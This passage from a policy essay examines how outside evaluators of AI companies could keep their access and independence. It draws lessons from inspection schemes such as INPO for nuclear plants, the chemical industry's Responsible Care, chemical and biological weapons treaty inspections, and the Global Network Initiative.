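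The prospect of a sale can affect a verifier even if no sale happens. Suppose an assessor's owners see a 10% chance that the company they are assessing will buy them for $5 billion, and a harsh report would cut that chance to 5%. The report would then cost them:

(10% − 5%) × $5 billion = $250 million.

Few assessors could earn enough in fees to make up for that. There is no evidence that Goodfire has softened any findings. A contract could reduce the temptation by banning purchase talks during an assessment and for a year or two afterwards. American law has a similar rule for accounting firms, which generally can't audit a company if one of the company's top finance executives worked on its audit for the firm within the past year.

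METR is a nonprofit, so it has no shares for a company to buy. But an AI company could hire away its best people one at a time, which would soon weaken a verifier with only a few teams.

### What can outlast the people who agreed

Contracts give verifiers some protection when leaders change, because the company remains bound whoever runs it. OpenAI can't demand that Apollo remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something its employees told Apollo, Mowshowitz notes, Apollo can tell readers so. A new chief executive would inherit these terms, but only until the four months ended. A notice period would protect access for longer. If a company had to give six months' notice before ending access, a new owner would probably have to release at least one model while verifiers still had access, and critics would have time to object.

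A director's duty to the public doesn't expire, but it is hard to enforce. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, investors with $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation can sue if its directors fail to balance its goals, but verifiers and the public can't. The directors would normally win if they had informed themselves, had no personal stake, and made a choice that a sensible person could approve. A board that replaced METR with a less critical evaluator could probably meet that standard.

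A statute is harder for a new owner to escape, as X found in Europe. But a presidential order is much less secure, since a future president could cancel Trump's orders as easily as Trump canceled Biden's.

Employees may be the strongest defenders of access that no law requires. OpenAI's staff reversed a board decision in less than a week, although they did so to bring back the chief executive and had their own shares to think about. Anthropic's employees now have a special class of shares that lets them vote on a few matters, which could make them important in any dispute over the trust. They joined a company that promised unusual openness, and some of them might leave if it shut METR out. But the listing tied much of their wealth to a public share price, and nobody yet knows whether they would still defend access if an embarrassing report could lower that price.

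## Which voluntary inspection schemes in other industries have lasted?

Outside verifiers have had deep access to AI companies for only about a year, which is too short to judge how well that access survives a scandal or a new chief executive. Other industries have run inspection schemes for decades, through many changes of owner and government. But a scheme can last without working, and at least one of these may have survived because it required so little.

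### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the American companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect all their plants. They reasoned that another accident at one company could ruin all of them, however careful the others had been. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls this step unusual because the companies oversee INPO but also gave it "ample authority" to press them to change.

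INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years, for roughly two weeks. The team includes staff from other companies' plants, who know where tired maintenance crews cut corners. They watch operators at work, read records and interview people at every level. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its plant ratings from the public but shows them to chief executives' peers, who can embarrass them over a poor score. Joseph Rees's 1994 study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes annual meetings at which its president showed the assembled chief executives how each company's plants had scored. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to this involvement of top executives and to harsh but private peer review, rather than to federal authority, penalties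 or public shame.

The history of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that peer pressure needed a regulator's backing. INPO criticized the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little in response. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing letter about its management, and the chairman and president soon left. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet." INPO rarely involves the NRC, but King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that it has twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and one of those cases ended in a shutdown.

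Insurance adds a financial penalty for leaving INPO or getting poor ratings. Plant owners insure one another through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. A company that left INPO would therefore have to explain its decision to its insurer as well as to its regulator and its peers.

Companies also earn more from a well-run plant. US reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by the late 2000s. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, that difference comes to about 2.6 million megawatt-hours a year, or $79 million at $30 per megawatt-hour. INPO isn't responsible for all of the improvement, since owners also learned to refuel faster and sold weak plants to better operators. No one can compare members with non-members to measure INPO's effect, because every American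 operator joined.

INPO also missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, as did the NRC. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure.

Confidentiality has probably helped the scheme last. In 1992, a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold INPO reports from a campaign group that had sued for them, partly because companies might otherwise stop supplying such material. But confidentiality also prevents people who live near a plant from reading its rating.

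INPO now has its first serious recruitment problem. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for suppliers. Many of the newcomers have never built a reactor, so they see the cost of inspection before they see any benefit. One of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because it didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Oklo, which Sam Altman has backed, hopes to join.

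Some of the newcomers' reluctance to join INPO may be reasonable. In a critical blog post, *Why is INPO far more effective than*, Devanney argues that the big utilities control INPO and don't want to help new competitors, and that a plant's dues are about as much as its liability insurance premium. INPO has invited the newcomers onto an advisory committee, but they would still be joining an organization whose rules their larger rivals wrote.

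The NRC plans to do fewer inspections of its own. Its chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does," and has defended the cuts by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Peach Bottom suggests that this culture depends partly on the NRC itself.

### Responsible Care and its missing sanctions

Chemical companies had a similar reason to police each other. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the main American trade group, made all its members adopt a program called Responsible Care.

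Jennifer Nash notes that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that people distrust or think inherently unsafe. In other industries they have little reason to, since a strict code may drive away members, who can benefit from much of the association's lobbying without paying dues.

Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 recommended practices, but it didn't require companies to cut pollution by a set amount. Companies weren't inspected. Instead, each graded its own progress every year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA). A CMA board member described the association's approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The CMA could expel a company that persistently ignored the program, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote their 2000 study.

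King and Lenox tested whether members nevertheless cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the yearly reports on toxic releases that federal law requires, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms belonged to the program in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

Some chemicals are far more harmful per ton than others, so King and Lenox weighted each release by toxicity. They based the weights on the size of accidental spill that a company must report, which ranges from one pound for the most dangerous substances to 5,000 pounds for mild ones. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given line of business would normally release each year, and scored each facility by how far its releases were above or below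 that estimate.

Companies that polluted heavily for their size and sector were more likely to join the program, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's total toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the period, but the faster decline after 1990 came from companies outside the program. King and Lenox suggest that the program's good reputation could shield members while campaigners focused on non-members.

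The second finding is uncertain. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test was weak, because it could detect an effect only among the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. It is safest to conclude only that the study found no sign that the program helped.

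Later research is mixed. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the program. But a separate study by the same researchers found that members had far fewer accidents. A plausible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms its neighbors.

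The industry responded to criticism. By October 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a single management system and added a compulsory security program that outsiders verified, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, later required members to have independent auditors certify their management systems. Like the AI management certificate that Anthropic holds, this certification mainly shows that a company has a management system, not that its pollution has fallen enough.

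### Why chemical companies accepted treaty inspectors and drug companies didn't

The CMA was much more open to inspection under a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, lets international inspectors visit civilian plants that make chemicals with possible military uses. Inspectors can spend up to 96 hours at a plant that handles the more sensitive of these chemicals, checking equipment and records and taking samples. The CMA spent years helping negotiators design these rules, then lobbied the US Senate to accept them.

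These inspections aren't voluntary for a company once its government has joined the treaty, and an American company that refuses one can be fined. But the industry could probably have stopped the United States from joining, since the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, only seven more than it needed.

Drug and biotechnology companies took the opposite side in a similar negotiation. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. From 1995 governments negotiated a protocol that would have added routine visits to civilian sites and investigations of suspected cheating. The American drug industry's trade group, PhRMA, would accept investigations based on evidence but opposed routine visits.

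Trial inspections partly explain the difference. From the late 1980s, governments and chemical companies held them at working plants, so companies learned what a visitor could find out and could ask for changes while the text was still being negotiated. Several governments tried out visits to biological sites in the 1990s, but American drug companies took little part. The best-known visit to those companies, a 1994 tour of Pfizer plants by Russian officials under a separate arrangement, went badly and left the industry more suspicious of foreign inspectors.

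The chemical treaty also penalized countries that stayed out. Members had to stop trading some listed chemicals with them after three years, and the CMA estimated that American companies could lose as much as $600 million a year in sales if the Senate rejected the treaty. Drug companies risked no comparable loss by opposing the biological protocol.

Both texts included rules to protect secrets. Under the chemical treaty, a plant can cover equipment that has nothing to do with the inspection, negotiate which rooms inspectors enter, and offer another way to settle a question if it refuses them a document. The draft biological protocol gave the host even more control over routine visits. American drug companies still objected, which suggests that confidentiality rules weren't enough by themselves.

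Chemical and drug companies had different secrets to protect. A sample from a chemical plant shows what the plant makes, but rarely how to make it cheaply by the ton. A drug company may have spent years breeding a microbe that produces its medicine efficiently, and a visitor who took a few cells could grow more. Researchers at Tufts University estimated in 2001 that it took about $800 million to bring a new drug to market. If a visit had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a secret worth that much, it would cost the company $800,000 on average. For a chemical process worth $10 million, the same risk would cost $10,000.

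The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001, partly because the drug industry objected. American officials also wanted to protect their own biodefense work and doubted that visits would catch violators. Chemical weapons programs usually need tons of material, whereas a germ weapons program can start with a vial and use the same tanks as a vaccine plant.

Inspections under the chemical weapons treaty have lasted. In the years before the pandemic, inspectors visited about 240 industrial sites annually. The treaty's strongest tool is the surprise inspection, which any member can demand at a suspicious site in another member country, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. The US law that put the treaty into effect lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country.

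### Tech companies and human rights

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) is the closest precedent in the technology industry. It grew out of a scandal over Yahoo, which had given the Chinese authorities information that helped them imprison a journalist. Members of Congress berated the company and proposed a law to restrict such cooperation. In 2008 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded GNI with human rights groups, academics and investors. Its members promise to protect users' privacy and free expression when governments demand data or censorship.

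An independent assessor examines each company in the Global Network Initiative (GNI) every two or three years. The assessor reviews the company's policies, interviews staff and looks at about eight real cases, such as a government's order to hand over a user's messages (GNI, *GNI Assessment Toolkit*, 2024). In the 2021–22 round, assessors conducted 114 interviews at 11 companies and reviewed 88 cases (GNI, *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments*, 2023).

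The company has a lot of control over its GNI assessment. It picks its assessor from an approved list and negotiates the fee. It may draft most of the report, leaving the assessor to check it. It then gets two chances to correct the text and remove confidential material before GNI's committee sees it. The company and the assessor choose the cases together, but if they reject one that the human rights groups and other non-company members suggested, the assessor has to explain why.

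The toolkit requires every assessor to state whether the company gave them enough information, and to comment on anything it withheld that materially affected their work. AI evaluators might want the same rule. METR did not negotiate the right to say something similar about redactions until 2026.

GNI's board, which includes companies as well as their critics, decides whether each company is making a good-faith effort "with improvement over time." It can demand corrections, put a company under special review or end its membership, according to Global Network Initiative's *Assessment FAQ*. But a "good-faith effort" is a generous standard, and the board found that all 11 companies met it in both the 2018–19 and 2021–22 rounds. The public reports combine the cases and keep most of them anonymous, so readers can't judge whether the board was too lenient.

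Secrecy has hurt the scheme's credibility from the start. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) acknowledged in its *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) that companies withheld some material in the first full assessments by claiming attorney-client privilege. American law also barred companies from discussing some secret surveillance orders. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left GNI in 2013 because it no longer believed companies could speak freely about these orders. Labowitz and Posner wrote in *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership* (2016) that GNI lacked the resources, staff and governance it needed.

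Companies can also leave without explaining why to a regulator. Telefónica and Millicom took part in the 2018–19 round of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) but don't appear in the later ones, and BT and Vodafone are missing from the list for 2024–25. GNI's lists don't give reasons. The scheme has still grown, from 11 companies in 2021–22 to 15 due for assessment in 2024–25. In November 2026 it admitted AppLogic Networks, according to GNI's *News & Media Releases*. Under its old name, Sandvine, that company spent part of 2024 on an American trade blacklist because Egypt had used its technology for censorship. Like the more polluting chemical firms, it has an unusually strong reason to want a respectable membership, though it may also have more to learn from one.

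It's hard to say how much GNI has changed its members' conduct. Ranking Digital Rights, a research group, found that telecom companies were less open about government-ordered network shutdowns in 2026 than four years earlier. Only three of the 12 companies it assessed disclosed how many shutdown demands they had received. Of those three, MTN and Telenor were on GNI's latest list and Telefónica wasn't.

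### When a promise is more than symbolic

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) covers a larger group of self-policing companies. It tracks American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 and examines which of the facilities that had committed to finding and reporting their own violations later complied better.

Facilities were more likely to keep their promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, but less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. A manager who volunteers because a penalty is coming may do just enough to avoid it, and is less likely to believe in the program than one who volunteers without such a threat. Facilities with poor records were also significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

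This helps explain why INPO and Responsible Care turned out so differently. The nuclear and chemical industries both feared for their reputations, but the NRC kept inspectors at every nuclear plant, while hardly anyone outside the chemical companies checked whether they followed their codes. It's also a reason to worry about the NRC's plan to inspect less on the grounds that INPO works so well.

The AI companies meet half of these conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged access in September 2026 without an explicit threat of penalties, which this evidence suggests is a good sign. But no regulator monitors them or their rivals the way the Environmental Protection Agency monitored those factories.

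### Features of the schemes that lasted

| Scheme | What a company gains by taking part | What refusing costs | Who stands behind the inspectors | Protection for secrets | How it fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Fewer shutdowns, cheaper insurance | Trouble with insurers, peers and the regulator | The NRC | Ratings stay private | Every US operator still belongs; start-ups hesitate |
| Responsible Care before certification | A better public image | Expulsion, in theory | Nobody | No outsiders to protect secrets from | Lasted, with no clear effect on pollution |
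| Chemical weapons inspections | Free trade in listed chemicals | Fines for the company; lost trade if its country stays out | Governments and an international body | Companies can limit what inspectors see | Routine visits continue |
| Proposed biological weapons visits | Very little | Very little | Governments, if they had agreed | Hosts would have controlled routine visits | Collapsed in 2001 |
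| GNI | Credibility with critics, advice | Loss of membership | Nobody | The company can remove material from reports | Growing, though some companies have gone |

INPO and the chemical treaty, the two schemes with the most demanding inspections, both gave companies a financial benefit and had government backing. Five cases are too few to show which mattered more. They suggest that confidentiality doesn't explain why some schemes are stronger than others, since nearly all of them have it.

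The comparison with AI is weakest on competition. Most American utilities in 1979 had a monopoly in their own region, so an engineer who saw how a distant plant maintained its pumps couldn't take away its customers. If AI companies copied INPO's teams, Google's engineers would be reading Anthropic's research plans. For that reason alone, AI companies need independent evaluators, who know less about how the work is done in practice.

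Nuclear inspectors also know what a well-run plant looks like, because reactors change slowly. INPO can visit every two years and find much the same reactor. An AI company might replace its best model several times in that period, and there is no agreed list of what a safe model should do. Without a measure like the pounds of toxic releases that King and Lenox used, an AI scheme as weak as Responsible Care could run for years before anyone could prove it wasn't working.

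Voluntary inspection should be easier in AI in one respect, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, and six of them have already signed the same accord. King and Lenox point out that INPO's small membership made it harder for any member to shirk unnoticed. But newcomers may not join, as INPO is finding, and some of the strongest newcomers in AI are Chinese companies outside the accord.

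An AI company's secrets are much more like a drug company's than a chemical company's, because a thief could copy a model's weights as easily as a microbe. The chemical treaty overcame milder objections by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. Governments could try the same with advanced chips. AI companies need those chips far more than drug companies needed anything the biological protocol could have withheld.
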